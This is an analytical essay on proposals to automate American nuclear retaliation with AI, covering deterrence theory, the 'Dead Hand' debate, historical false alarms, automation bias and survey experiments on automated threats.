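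They note that leaders tend to overestimate their control over events and play down the chance of accidents, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use risk as a tool. The challenger decides whether to withdraw based on the danger it perceives, which can differ from the danger that actually kills people. If the real risk is 10 per cent and the challenger thinks it is 3, the challenger will stay, and the defender will have exchanged a loss of 20 for an average loss of 28.

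Pretending to be out of control may not work either. In 1969 President Nixon sent 18 bombers with thermonuclear weapons towards Soviet airspace, hoping to convince Moscow and Hanoi that he might do anything to end the Vietnam War. North Vietnamese officials concluded that he was a calculating man trying to manipulate them. Pauly and McDermott add that the ploy might have failed even if the officials had believed him, because there is little point in giving in to a madman who may attack anyway.

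Pauly and McDermott claim that leaders must choose, except when a doomsday machine already exists. Such a machine escapes the objection because its owner made the important choice earlier, by switching it on at a time when a calm leader might do so.

Systems that automate only part of the response still leave the outcome dependent on people. The officers in the bunker of the Soviet Perimeter system could have hesitated or panicked. A machine that fired a single nuclear weapon as a warning would leave the next decision to the enemy's leaders.

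### Autonomy as a source of uncertainty

A state can also use automation to create risk deliberately. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a state might automate more of its nuclear command and control so that everyone in a conflict, presumably including the state itself, becomes less sure what would trigger a launch. They expect this to appeal most to militarily weaker states, as with an open threat of automatic escalation. Such a state would not need a leader with a reputation for rage, because the uncertainty would come from the system.

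Complex software can behave in ways its builders do not expect. Horowitz and colleagues recount that in 2007 a software fault caused eight American F-22 fighters to lose navigation and some communications when they crossed the International Date Line. Automation can also link the parts of a system so tightly that one action sets off another before a person can intervene. Operators could lose control of uncrewed vehicles carrying nuclear weapons, or an enemy could hack them. Horowitz and colleagues treat all of these as hazards to avoid, but a government could choose to accept them to frighten an opponent.

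A learned system whose trigger nobody can state exactly is a poor basis for a clear commitment. Not knowing the trigger is an advantage if the aim is uncertainty, because an adversary that does not know where the line is may stay well away from it.

For this to work, though, the danger has to depend on what the challenger does. Suppose the system has a 10 per cent chance of starting a war even if the challenger withdraws. Withdrawing is then worth −10 to the challenger instead of 0, and staying is worse only if it carries a risk of war above 18 per cent. If the system is equally likely to malfunction whatever the challenger does, it gives the challenger no reason to leave, so the owner runs the risk without any deterrent benefit and might not find this out until afterwards.

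### Comparing the two methods

An unpredictable autonomous system differs enough from an ordinary crisis to deserve its own column.

| | Certain automated response | Risk from a crisis under human command | Risk from an unpredictable autonomous system |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the adversary must believe | The machine is on and would respond to this particular act | Events could get out of hand if the confrontation continues | The system might launch, and is more likely to if the adversary presses on |
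| Who controls the level of danger | The owner sets the trigger, then the adversary decides whether to cross it | Both sides, imperfectly | The owner to some extent, through design and deployment, but with little precision |
| Whether compliance ends the danger | Yes, apart from malfunctions, while the machine waits | Usually, as both sides stand their forces down | Only if the system recognises compliance or the owner can restrain it |

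The danger in a crisis is easier to believe than a threat of automated retaliation, because the adversary can see ships, troops and alerts but not a machine's software, and its own forces are part of the danger. A crisis also lets both sides increase the danger gradually, though neither can measure it well. Schelling illustrated the value of a gradual increase with a driver who threatens an armed hitchhiker by speeding up until the hitchhiker throws away his gun. If the car were safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to crash at sixty, the driver would have no useful speed.

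Ending the danger matters most for compellence, when the adversary must act and the danger may begin before it has time to comply. Schelling therefore wanted the risk to be small at any one time. He wrote that the ideal device would be a black box containing a roulette wheel, with a stated chance each day of starting a total war. It would run until the Russians met his demands, and he would show them that he could not stop it.

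The box combines the two methods, since the mechanism is fully automatic but the danger on any one day is limited. Schelling thought that making it more automatic might make it less risky, because the enemy would have less reason to prolong the crisis to test the owner's nerve. With a 1 per cent daily risk, a challenger that believed in the box and could comply should do so on the first day. But if the challenger could not comply, or did not believe in the box, the daily risks would accumulate. War would be more likely than not within ten weeks, and the owner would be unable to prevent it.

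## The 2019 proposal for automated American nuclear retaliation

In August 2019, two specialists in American nuclear forces suggested that the United States might need a real version of the machines that Kahn and Schelling had described as thought experiments. Adam Lowther was director of research at the Louisiana Tech Research Institute, and Curtis McGiffin, a retired Air Force colonel, was an associate dean at the Air Force Institute of Technology. *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019), published on the national security website War on the Rocks, proposed an "automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". "Dead Hand" is a nickname for the Soviet Perimeter system.

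In "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'," Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin worried mainly that a president might not have time to order retaliation, and that Russia or China might see an opportunity in this. They were less worried that a president would choose to concede rather than retaliate.

### Less time to decide

In the 1950s Soviet bombers needed hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut the flight time to about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched missiles to about 15. Lowther and McGiffin argued that newer weapons would shorten it further or make an attack harder to spot. Hypersonic glide vehicles launch on a ballistic missile and then glide at close to twenty times the speed of sound. They can manoeuvre, so their target may stay unclear until the last few seconds. Hypersonic cruise missiles fly under power at around five times the speed of sound. Most other cruise missiles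 are slower, but they fly low and take roundabout routes, which makes them hard for radar to follow. One Russian firm sells a launcher that looks like a shipping container.

Lowther and McGiffin expected an enemy to use such weapons first against nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, the people and systems through which a government controls its nuclear weapons and orders their use. American planners call the full peacetime network the "thick line" and the few links meant to survive an attack the "thin line". Lowther and McGiffin doubted the assumptions behind the thin line.

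Lowther and McGiffin's best-known figure is that a president may have at most six minutes to decide. Earlier in the article they quote Rich Moore, an engineer at RAND, who said that a hypersonic cruise missile might take six minutes from launch to impact. If the figure comes from that estimate, the president would have less than six minutes, because sensors must detect the missile, officers must reach the president, and the order must go out before impact. The enemy would also have to fire the missile from fairly close by, since at five times the speed of sound it covers very roughly 550 kilometres in six minutes. Lowther and McGiffin said that these missiles were still in development.

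Lowther and McGiffin's last premise is that deterrence works if an adversary believes it cannot destroy the United States by surprise, prevent retaliation or cut American leaders off from their forces. They thought that shrinking decision time was weakening this belief. They offer a good deal of evidence about missiles, but much less about what Russian or Chinese leaders think.

### Deciding before the attack

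The current American sequence is to detect an attack, decide on a response and direct forces to carry it out. Lowther and McGiffin would have the president decide first, choosing in advance which response should follow each kind of attack. Software would then detect an attack, select one of the approved responses and direct the strike.

Lowther and McGiffin gave few technical details. As an example of how the system might work, they pointed to a program at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that tries to make sense of events from their context and timing. They conceded that AI had many failures and that training would be difficult, since a program can learn the board game Go through repeated play but cannot practise on real nuclear wars. They therefore thought a narrow system for recognising attacks and matching them to plans would be easier to build than a general one. They also thought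 AI that merely assisted a president would ease the time pressure only "to a small degree".

Lowther and McGiffin said that their system would be far more than a "dead man" switch like Perimeter, because it would assess the incoming attack and determine the response itself. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, pointed out that such a system would not necessarily wait for a nuclear explosion before launching. Perimeter, and even Kahn's Doomsday Machine, waited for bombs to go off. Launching earlier would save minutes, but without the best evidence that an attack is real.

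### Three other ways out

Lowther and McGiffin presented AI as the last of four options. The first was to build forces that could absorb a surprise attack and still retaliate, for example by putting land-based missiles on roads and railways instead of in silos. They granted that this might deter an attack, but objected that the country would have to accept many deaths in the first strike and might lose its leaders and part of its arsenal. It would also have to change a modernisation plan already expected to cost $494 billion over ten years.

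The second was pre-emption. The United States would spend more on intelligence and strike first if it saw an enemy preparing to attack. Lowther and McGiffin called this "antithetical to American values" but thought it might be better than the destruction of American society. Peter Singer, a fellow at the think tank New America, told Motherboard, a technology site, that this part of the article stood out to him even more than the AI. He was right to single it out, because a pre-emptive strike relies on a guess about what the enemy will do, while automated retaliation at least requires signs that an attack has been launched.

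The third option was to shorten the adversary's own decision time by placing missiles near its borders or coasts. This was meant to make the danger intolerable to both sides so that they would negotiate, as the United States and the Soviet Union did before their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The objection was that if one nuclear power, such as China, refused to take part, a race for the ability to strike first would follow.

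Lowther and McGiffin wrote that America's choice among these options was "not our primary concern". They mainly wanted readers to accept that the existing modernisation plan did not deal with the loss of time. Lowther repeated this that October in a reply to critics, *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2019), where he said that the original article's title had been deliberately provocative and complained that critics had burned a straw man "at the stake for heresy". It is a little hard to believe that the choice was not their main concern, since the original article's title names only one of the options and its opening section recommends it.

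### How much of the argument needs tied hands

A faster system would help a president who wants to retaliate but may run out of time. Suppose, for illustration, that it raised the chance of the order getting out before the attack cuts communications from 50 to 95 per cent. It would still not make a president who would rather concede any more likely to give the order.

| System | Chance of retaliation if the president is 90% likely to want it | Chance of retaliation if the president is 5% likely to want it |
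|---|---|---|
| Present speed, no later chance to retaliate | 45% | 2.5% |
| Faster system, president still decides | 86% | 5% |
| Present speed, but surviving forces have a 90% chance of retaliating later if the first order fails | 86% | 5% |
| Automatic system that works 95% of the time | 95% | 95% |

If the president is willing to retaliate, a faster system or a force that can wait is nearly as effective as an automatic system. Either would deter even the desperate challenger in the earlier calculations, who attacks unless the chance of retaliation is above 64 per cent. If the president is reluctant, neither helps much, because the chance of retaliation stays below the 9 per cent needed for deterrence in the original crisis game. Only the automatic system raises the chance above that level.

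The 2019 article is almost entirely about a president who is willing to retaliate. Faster detection, better communications and a plan prepared in advance would still leave the president free to reject the plan. Letting the software launch without asking the president again would remove that choice, but this matters only if the president is alive, informed and inclined to hold back. Lowther and McGiffin want retaliation to look guaranteed, but they do not discuss a president who is reluctant to retaliate, which is the case that interested Schelling.

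### O'Brien's reply

Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, rejected the proposal in September in *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019), published in War on the Rocks. He first disputed that Russia's new weapons had changed much. He wrote that the Avangard glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile over a long route, so it gives American leaders more time. They might not know where the weapons would land, but they would probably know how many were coming. He also argued that the nuclear-powered Poseidon torpedo, another new weapon, could threaten ports but could hardly reach an inland target such as an Air Force base in Nebraska.

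O'Brien gave no flight times for the Avangard, and his point does not cover a fast missile launched from near the coast. For that case, he argued that the danger is decades old. Soviet submarines could have fired cruise missiles at Washington during the Cold War, and the United States responded by spreading its leaders among several fixed and mobile sites. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that something has changed, but it is less reassuring if Washington was too vulnerable all along.

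He also thought that Lowther and McGiffin had misread Russia's intentions. President Putin had said publicly that the new weapons were meant to get through missile defences, which fits a long-standing Russian fear that the United States could strike first and then shoot down Russia's remaining missiles. If so, Russia was trying to protect its own ability to retaliate, although the same weapons could also be used to kill a president.

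A stronger objection is that some American missile submarines would be at sea and able to retaliate even if an enemy destroyed their bases. Michael Horowitz similarly told Field that a country with a secure second strike can tolerate some loss of warning time because it can always retaliate later. Lowther and McGiffin reply that a second strike means there has already been a first. This is true, but an automatic launch would not stop missiles already in flight either. It might save American missiles from being destroyed in their silos, but that matters much less if the submarines are enough to deter the attack.

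Lowther gives a better answer in his October article, where he worries that both the thick and thin lines might fail before anyone can direct a response, leaving surviving submarines without orders. Most of O'Brien's remedies address this problem. He suggested mobile command posts, backup infrastructure and mid-air refuelling for the next Air Force One, so that a president could stay aloft for longer. Submarines could also carry a Letter of Last Resort, as British ones do. Each new British prime minister writes one to tell submarine captains what to do if an attack destroys London. The prime minister makes the decision before any attack, much as Lowther and McGiffin wanted, but the captain does not have to act on it within six minutes. O'Brien called these steps affordable, although he gave no cost estimates.

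Finally, O'Brien doubted that software could handle the information available in a nuclear crisis. An adversary would feed American sensors false data before the fighting began, and the fighting might then destroy sensors and communications links. A program playing Go always has the true position of every piece, but a system monitoring a war could receive false or incomplete data. He asked what advantage a system designed to tolerate such gaps would have over the humans it replaced. A more sensitive system could presumably mistake the gaps for an attack.

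Lowther replied that people make mistakes too, that layers of safeguards had prevented disaster so far, and that the limits of AI in 2019 might not last. He was right that the technology would improve, but a better model would still lack the data from a destroyed satellite, and it may be unable to detect false inputs if nearly all of them are false.

O'Brien supported using AI to advise people, but not to decide for them. In 1962 American intelligence photographed a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and later photographed it unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the pictures until January 1963, after the missile crisis had ended. O'Brien thought software that could make such connections quickly would be invaluable.

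### The 2024 restatement

Critics also found the proposal vague. In *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control*, Reiner and Wehsener (2019) thought it more useful to ask which parts of NC3 could safely use modern machine learning. From public sources, they identified 99 of what may be more than 200 component systems and judged about 39 per cent of the 99 plausible candidates. These were mostly in areas such as signal processing and communications, and none required automated retaliation.

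In March 2024, Lowther and McGiffin returned to War on the Rocks with *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, in which they quoted this criticism. They argued that the need for such a system had grown because China and North Korea were expanding their arsenals and Russia had invaded Ukraine and repeatedly made nuclear threats. They also described the system in much more detail.

In peacetime the president would review possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. The system could run in two modes. In manual mode it would process warnings quickly and show the president the chosen response that best fitted the attack, but the president would still decide. In automatic mode it would select the response and authorise it without the president. Lowther and McGiffin said this avoided giving AI "decision-making authority", since the president had already decided. But the software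 would still have to determine whether an attack was under way and which scenario it resembled, and a mistake about either could start a war.

The clearest case of tying hands is their example of a crisis in which the president switches the system to automatic and tells the adversary that it will respond to any strike on the United States. The purpose is to encourage restraint, which is Schelling's argument in a form that the 2019 article lacked. If the system normally stays in manual mode, however, it would not solve the original problem, because a surprise attack in peacetime would still leave the president with a few minutes to decide. Automatic mode would help in a crisis, when the government already has some warning and could also send submarines to sea or move its leaders.

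To reduce errors, several algorithms of different designs would have to agree before the system passed an assessment on, and a human would step in if they disagreed. If there were three algorithms, each wrongly reported an attack once in a hundred tests, and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong only once in a million tests. But if they all relied on the same faulty sensor, their agreement would be very weak evidence of an attack. Lowther and McGiffin wanted to keep the existing practice of checking infrared satellites against radar, which reduces this risk. Requiring agreement can also slow the response. If each algorithm detects a real attack 95 per cent of the time, all three will do so only about 86 per cent of the time, and the other cases go back to a human who has very few minutes left.

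Lowther and McGiffin admitted that a president might not agree to choose responses in advance. They noted that presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear command exercises, and thought taking part in a realistic one might change a president's mind. They did not mention O'Brien or discuss missile submarines, so they left his strongest objection unanswered.

### What officials said

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, had read the 2019 article and rejected the idea that America needed a dead hand. According to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019), he said, "My immediate answer is 'No. We do not.'" Although he told a conference at Georgetown University that September that nobody was keener on bringing AI into the Defense Department, he made an exception for nuclear command and control. He cited the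 immaturity of the technology, an objection that could weaken with time, but he also called nuclear command and control "the ultimate human decision".

Other commanders have supported AI in NC3 without supporting automatic retaliation. General John Hyten, a former head of Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, said that AI could "play an important part", as Reiner and Wehsener report. General Anthony Cotton, then head of the command, told reporters in August 2024 that they would find no WOPR there, referring to the computer that controls nuclear missiles in the 1983 film *WarGames* (The Washington Times, 2024).

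Later that year, Cotton said that AI would improve decision-making but that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us", as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *AI 'Will Enhance' Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*. He was not commenting on Lowther and McGiffin either time, but his position is compatible with something like their manual mode and rules out the automatic one.

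## The case for human control and the always-never dilemma

Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode would make American retaliation after an attack more certain, but it could also start a war when nobody had attacked. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this tension the always-never dilemma. A government wants its nuclear weapons always to work when a legitimate leader orders their use and never to work otherwise, but most steps towards one aim make the other harder. Political scientist Scott Sagan wrote that politicians had asked American commanders "to do the impossible" (reproduced on the blog page *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*).

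According to War on the Rocks, governments have shifted over time between delegating authority and holding it tightly, depending on domestic politics, civil-military relations and how urgent a quick response seemed. In extreme cases, a preference for "always" could lead to a dead hand.

### What automation gains and loses

Under human control, retaliation requires both a warning and a person who acts on it. That person may recognize a false warning but may also fail to act on a real one, so human control makes "never" easier to achieve and "always" harder. Suppose that after a real warning the order gets out half the time, and that leaders would launch on one false alarm in a hundred. A machine that launched on every warning would double the chance of retaliation after a real warning, but it would also make a launch after a false alarm a hundred times as likely.

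Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, suggests that autocratic leaders may accept more risk from automation because they distrust their own soldiers and want to be sure that nobody disobeys a launch order.

Warning sensors involve a similar trade-off. American satellites look for the heat of missile engines, but other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can look much the same. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, reported to the Senate that a system sensitive enough to catch every launch also picks up many harmless events. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, American command posts held 147 conferences about detections of possible threats to North America. Only four incidents were escalated to a "threat assessment conference" with more senior officers, and none of the four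 was an attack.

### How a machine could retaliate by mistake

The simplest cause is a sensor error. In October 1979, a radar misidentified part of an old rocket falling out of orbit as a submarine-launched missile, which led to one of the four conferences.

A machine can also correctly follow a rule that is wrong. In March 1980 Soviet submarines launched four missiles in a training exercise, and the projected path of one looked unusual enough to cause another of the conferences. The sensors had correctly detected missiles in flight, but a machine programmed to treat every such launch as an attack would have started a war.

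Software may also encounter a situation its designers did not foresee. This danger is greater for a learned system because there are few real attacks to train it on.

Someone might also deceive the machine. Russia would have little reason to fake a Russian attack on the United States and provoke retaliation against itself, but a third party might. A clumsy attempt to disable the sensors could also trigger retaliation. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, noted that an enemy could spoof or black out the American warning radars, but that this could itself count as a sign of attack. That inference is sensible for an officer who can then look for other evidence, but a machine that applied it as a rule would treat a broken radar as a reason to launch.

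Finally, a human supervisor may defer to a machine that is wrong, so keeping a person involved does not remove all these dangers.

### Four famous false alarms

The American radar at Thule in Greenland began operating on 30 September 1960. Five days later it picked up echoes from the rising moon and reported a possible missile attack. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) says that the signals reaching NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command responsible for missile warning, indicated an attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. Wright found that some accounts describe a calm check and others a "sense of panic". Wainstein and colleagues, in their history for the Defense Department, support the calmer version. The radar had not predicted any points of impact, and both NORAD and the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, treated the alarm as false.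 Nobody had considered the moon when designing the system, but engineers soon found a way to filter out its echoes.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a large Soviet attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes an account by Robert Gates, later secretary of defense, of what happened next. A military aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to say that 250 missiles were on their way, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning Carter when the aide called again to say that other warning systems had reported no launches. During the alert, ten fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him.

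Many accounts, including the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, blame the false alarm on a technician who loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion. Software that simulated a Soviet attack was being used to test NORAD's computers, and its output somehow reached the live warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

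A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarms of June 1980. NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending messages with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go. The chip randomly changed some zeros to twos. Early on 3 June the Strategic Air Command's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. NORAD's sensors had detected nothing, but NORAD could not see what its equipment was sending to the other command posts. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, worked out from declassified documents that the alert lasted 33 minutes. Three days later NORAD was running the same equipment to find the fault when the false numbers came back, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

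Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983 when the warning system reported an American attack. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes this as a time of high tension over new missiles in Europe. Petrov told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He doubted the satellites, and Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that ground radar showed nothing unusual. He also seems to have reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The usual explanation is that the satellites mistook sunlight reflected off high clouds for the heat of missile engines.

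### What an automatic system would have done

The answer depends on the rule that the machine followed.

| False alarm | Machine that acts on the warning alone | Machine that requires both satellites and radar to detect missiles |
|---|---|---|
| October 1960 | Might have launched, but not if its rule required predicted points of impact | Could not have existed, as the United States had no working warning satellites |
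| November 1979 | Almost certainly would have launched | Would not have launched |
| June 1980 | Probably would have launched, unless its rule required a consistent number of missiles | Would not have launched |
| September 1983 | Probably would have launched, unless its rule required a larger attack | Would not have launched |

These are guesses about machines that nobody built. For a machine that relied on the warning alone, the 1979 answer is the most certain, because the false data simulated a full Soviet attack and contained nothing obviously absurd. The right-hand column is fairly certain too, since PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* confirms that neither satellites nor radars showed an attack in 1979. But it assumes that the machine took its data directly from the sensors. If the data had come through NORAD's faulty computers, both kinds of sensor might have seemed to report an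 attack. A machine that waited for nuclear explosions, like Kahn's, would not have gone off in any of the four cases.

Horowitz probably overstates the risk in writing that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. Petrov could not launch anything himself, several levels of command were above him, and Soviet plans at the time appear to have required waiting for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Some specialists are less sure that leaders with only a couple of minutes to decide would have waited. An automatic system connected to the satellites would have removed all these chances to notice the mistake.

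### Why most alarms may be false

Even if a warning system detects nearly every attack, most of its alarms can be false if real attacks are rare. Suppose that a real attack comes once in 1,000 years, and that the system detects 99 per cent of real attacks but also gives a false alarm once in 100 years. Over 100,000 years, the system would detect 99 of 100 attacks and give 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of the 1,099 alarms, or about 9 per cent, would be real.

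If a machine launched on every alarm, the chance of a false launch would be 1 per cent a year. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent.

Nobody knows the true rates. Four threat assessment conferences in 18 months suggest that serious false alarms used to happen much more often than once a century, although a well-designed machine would have ignored some of those incidents.

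The chance of a real attack also rises in a crisis. If it reached 1 per cent in one tense month, an alarm from the same system then would be real about 92 per cent of the time. This is a good argument for Lowther and McGiffin's idea of switching to automatic only in a crisis. But a crisis would probably bring more false alarms too, as both sides moved forces and perhaps jammed each other's sensors. If false alarms became ten times as common, the chance that an alarm was real would fall to about 55 per cent.

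People may also be worse at spotting false alarms in a crisis. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that relations with Moscow were fairly calm in November 1979, so staff were sceptical of the warning from the start. Sagan argued that if political tension had been higher, or if Soviet missile tests had been under way, officials might have been jumpier and launched bombers or done something worse.

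### How much accident risk is worth accepting

A government might accept some risk of accidental war if the machine prevented enough attacks. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance over a given period that a challenger will attack and the defender will concede, and that a machine would deter this attack completely. In the crisis game the defender loses 20 points from such an attack, so the machine prevents an average loss of 2 points. The defender loses 100 points in an accidental war, so the machine is worth having only if the chance of one over the same period is below 2 per cent.

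The limit depends on what the machine prevents. The table uses a 50-year period and assumes, as before, that the defender loses 95 in a devastating nuclear attack even if it does not retaliate.

| What the machine prevents | Average saving | Highest acceptable chance of accidental war | Equivalent rate of false launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of a limited attack | 2 | 2% | One in about 2,500 years |
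| 10% chance of a devastating nuclear attack | 9.5 | 9.5% | One in about 500 years |
| 1% chance of a devastating nuclear attack | 0.95 | 0.95% | One in about 5,200 years |

The last row is probably closest to the position of the United States, whose submarines already deter most nuclear attacks. A machine would add deterrence only against attacks that existing forces would not have deterred.

A machine with one false launch per century would fail all three tests. It would not be worth having even if a limited attack were certain without it, because a 39 per cent chance of losing 100 is worse than a certain loss of 20.

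These limits are for a machine that deters every attack, and they would be lower for one that did not. If one in ten of the limited attacks still happened, the machine would retaliate and the defender would lose 100 each time. The acceptable chance of accidental war would then fall from 2 per cent to 1 per cent.

It would also be very hard to show that a machine was safe enough. To be 95 per cent confident that false launches happened less than once in 2,500 years, engineers would need more than 7,000 years of operation without a false launch. They could run simulations instead, but those would cover only the situations that somebody had thought of. In 1960, an American early-warning radar mistook the rising moon for a missile attack, which its designers had not foreseen.

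### People make mistakes too

Lowther replied to O'Brien that people also make mistakes. Horowitz agrees that people who are tired, angry or badly trained make deadly errors, and he thinks algorithms could sometimes do better.

A person may also fail to correct the machine. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as a hostile missile, and the battery's human crew did not correct the mistake. A fully automatic battery would almost certainly have fired too, since the error was already in the software's classification. Horowitz attributes that year's Patriot friendly-fire incidents to false confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from foe.

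Psychologists call this tendency to trust a machine too much automation bias. Horowitz describes research by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and they followed its bad advice even when that advice contradicted their training and other, completely reliable indicators. In separate research, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people who know only a little about AI tend to be overconfident in it. Training should therefore help, and Horowitz thinks that slightly too much distrust could even be useful in missile warning.

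People disagree about how well human judgement worked in June 1980. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked, because people recognised the false data and prevented any irrevocable step. The command posts noticed that the sensors had detected nothing, and that the numbers they were receiving followed no sensible pattern and differed from post to post.

Podvig is less impressed, because he thinks the officers followed their checklists despite the sensor data in front of them. On 3 June, NORAD reported that all was clear about three minutes after the first false reading. Eleven minutes later, the Pentagon's duty officer called a conference anyway. After another ten minutes he raised it to a threat assessment conference, which led an airborne command post to take off in the Pacific. Podvig suspects that a sophisticated AI assessment would be harder to dismiss than a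 screen of random numbers, especially if NORAD did not know how the software had produced it.

Both interpretations seem partly right. People did prevent a disaster in 1980, but they were slow, and the false data were unusually easy to recognise. The more realistic alarm of 1979 came within a minute of reaching the president. A few harmless false alarms also do not prove that people are reliable. Even if leaders launched in response to one in five serious false alarms, there would be about a one-in-three chance of getting through five such alarms without a war.

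An officer who has seen many false alarms is less likely to start a war by accident, but may also be slower to recognise a real attack. Hart and Goldwater worried that an enemy might send stray data into the warning system before a real attack, so that officers would be looking for a computer fault when the missiles arrived.

### Better warning and secure forces

Better technology can reduce false alarms and give people more time. Wainstein and colleagues expected infrared satellites to increase the warning of a missile attack over the North Pole from 15 minutes to perhaps 27. Horowitz thinks AI might also recognise launches faster, giving leaders more time to think and making a hasty response to a false warning less likely.

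But new equipment can bring new faults. The message that caused the trouble in 1980 was sent only to test the communication lines. Even if detection improves, that is mainly a reason to give the people in charge better information. It would justify removing them only if false alarms became extremely rare.

Horowitz's main argument is that states are less likely to take risks with AI if they are confident in their second-strike capability, since they can wait and retaliate later. Waiting does not remove the fear of decapitation, which motivated the Soviet Perimeter system. Horowitz expects vulnerable nuclear states, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting.

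AI could also make second-strike forces less secure by helping an enemy find them. Drones might track mobile missile launchers, and networks of sensors might track submarines. Horowitz doubts that this will be easy, because a launcher can move before a weapon reaches it, and underwater drones have limited power and communications. His argument is a prediction, since he admits that there is hardly any evidence yet about how militaries will use AI in their nuclear forces.

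Other recent writers, including some who want more AI elsewhere, mostly agree that people should keep control of the launch decision. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Peters (2026) wants the Pentagon to use large language models to study how conflicts might escalate. But he thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) sees a growing international consensus for human control, and cites the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control nuclear launches.

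A human decision offers little protection if the information behind it is wrong. The nuclear security organisation NTI (2025), which interviewed 32 experts, raised the concern that a human in the loop may be "necessary but insufficient" because AI and other new technologies can make that information unreliable. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that software might give commanders a list of responses that leaves out more creative solutions. A president with full authority to choose could then never see the best option.

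Horowitz suggests that countries agree to keep a human in control of nuclear launches even if they use AI for early warning. He expects states with insecure second-strike forces to be less willing to sign.

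## Do automated threats make people back down?

Automated retaliation might start a war by accident, so it is worth considering only if it deters better than an ordinary threat. Hardly any historical evidence exists on this, so Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments in Britain for "Delegating Destruction", two with members of the public and one with Members of Parliament. The public found an automated nuclear threat more believable than a similar threat under human control. MPs did not find it more believable, but they were somewhat less willing to defy it than the human-controlled threat.

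### The scenario

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) uses a hypothetical scenario set in 2030. The war in Ukraine formally ended in 2025, and Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, has since invaded Estonia. According to an earlier version of the paper, all participants first read a vague warning from Putin, which did not mention nuclear weapons. He told NATO not to attack Russian forces in Estonia with missiles or strike aircraft, and noted that Russian radars and satellites could detect such an attack.

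Respondents then read a harsher version, in which Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at military or civilian targets in Britain and other European countries "at the first sign" that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft. Schwartz and Horowitz chose "at least one" because people might dismiss a threat of all-out nuclear war as suicidal.

Half the public respondents then read that Putin would make the final decision. The other half read that Russia's artificial intelligence systems would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft, and that "a computer—rather than Putin—would make the final decision". In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that Putin had given the order. In the automated version, they also confirmed that the system was on.

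Schwartz and Horowitz measured credibility by asking respondents for the percentage chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's red line. They measured effectiveness by asking, on a seven-point scale, whether Britain should join other NATO forces in crossing it. They also asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO did not cross the line. The public surveys included further questions about the threat from Russia, military spending and British nuclear disarmament.

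It is hard for any threat to work in this case because Britain has nuclear weapons and a treaty obligation to defend Estonia, and Putin has made nuclear threats over Ukraine without carrying them out. But Russia has built a partly automated system before and has accepted enormous losses in Ukraine, which makes it easier for a threat to work.

### The public's answers

The table shows how answers changed when the threat was automated instead of under human control.

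| | Public, September 2023 (800 people) | Public, February 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, October 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change |
| Willingness to cross the line | Down | Down, but not significantly | Down about 9 points |
| Chance of nuclear use by mistake if NATO does not cross it | Up more than 13 points | Up | No significant change |

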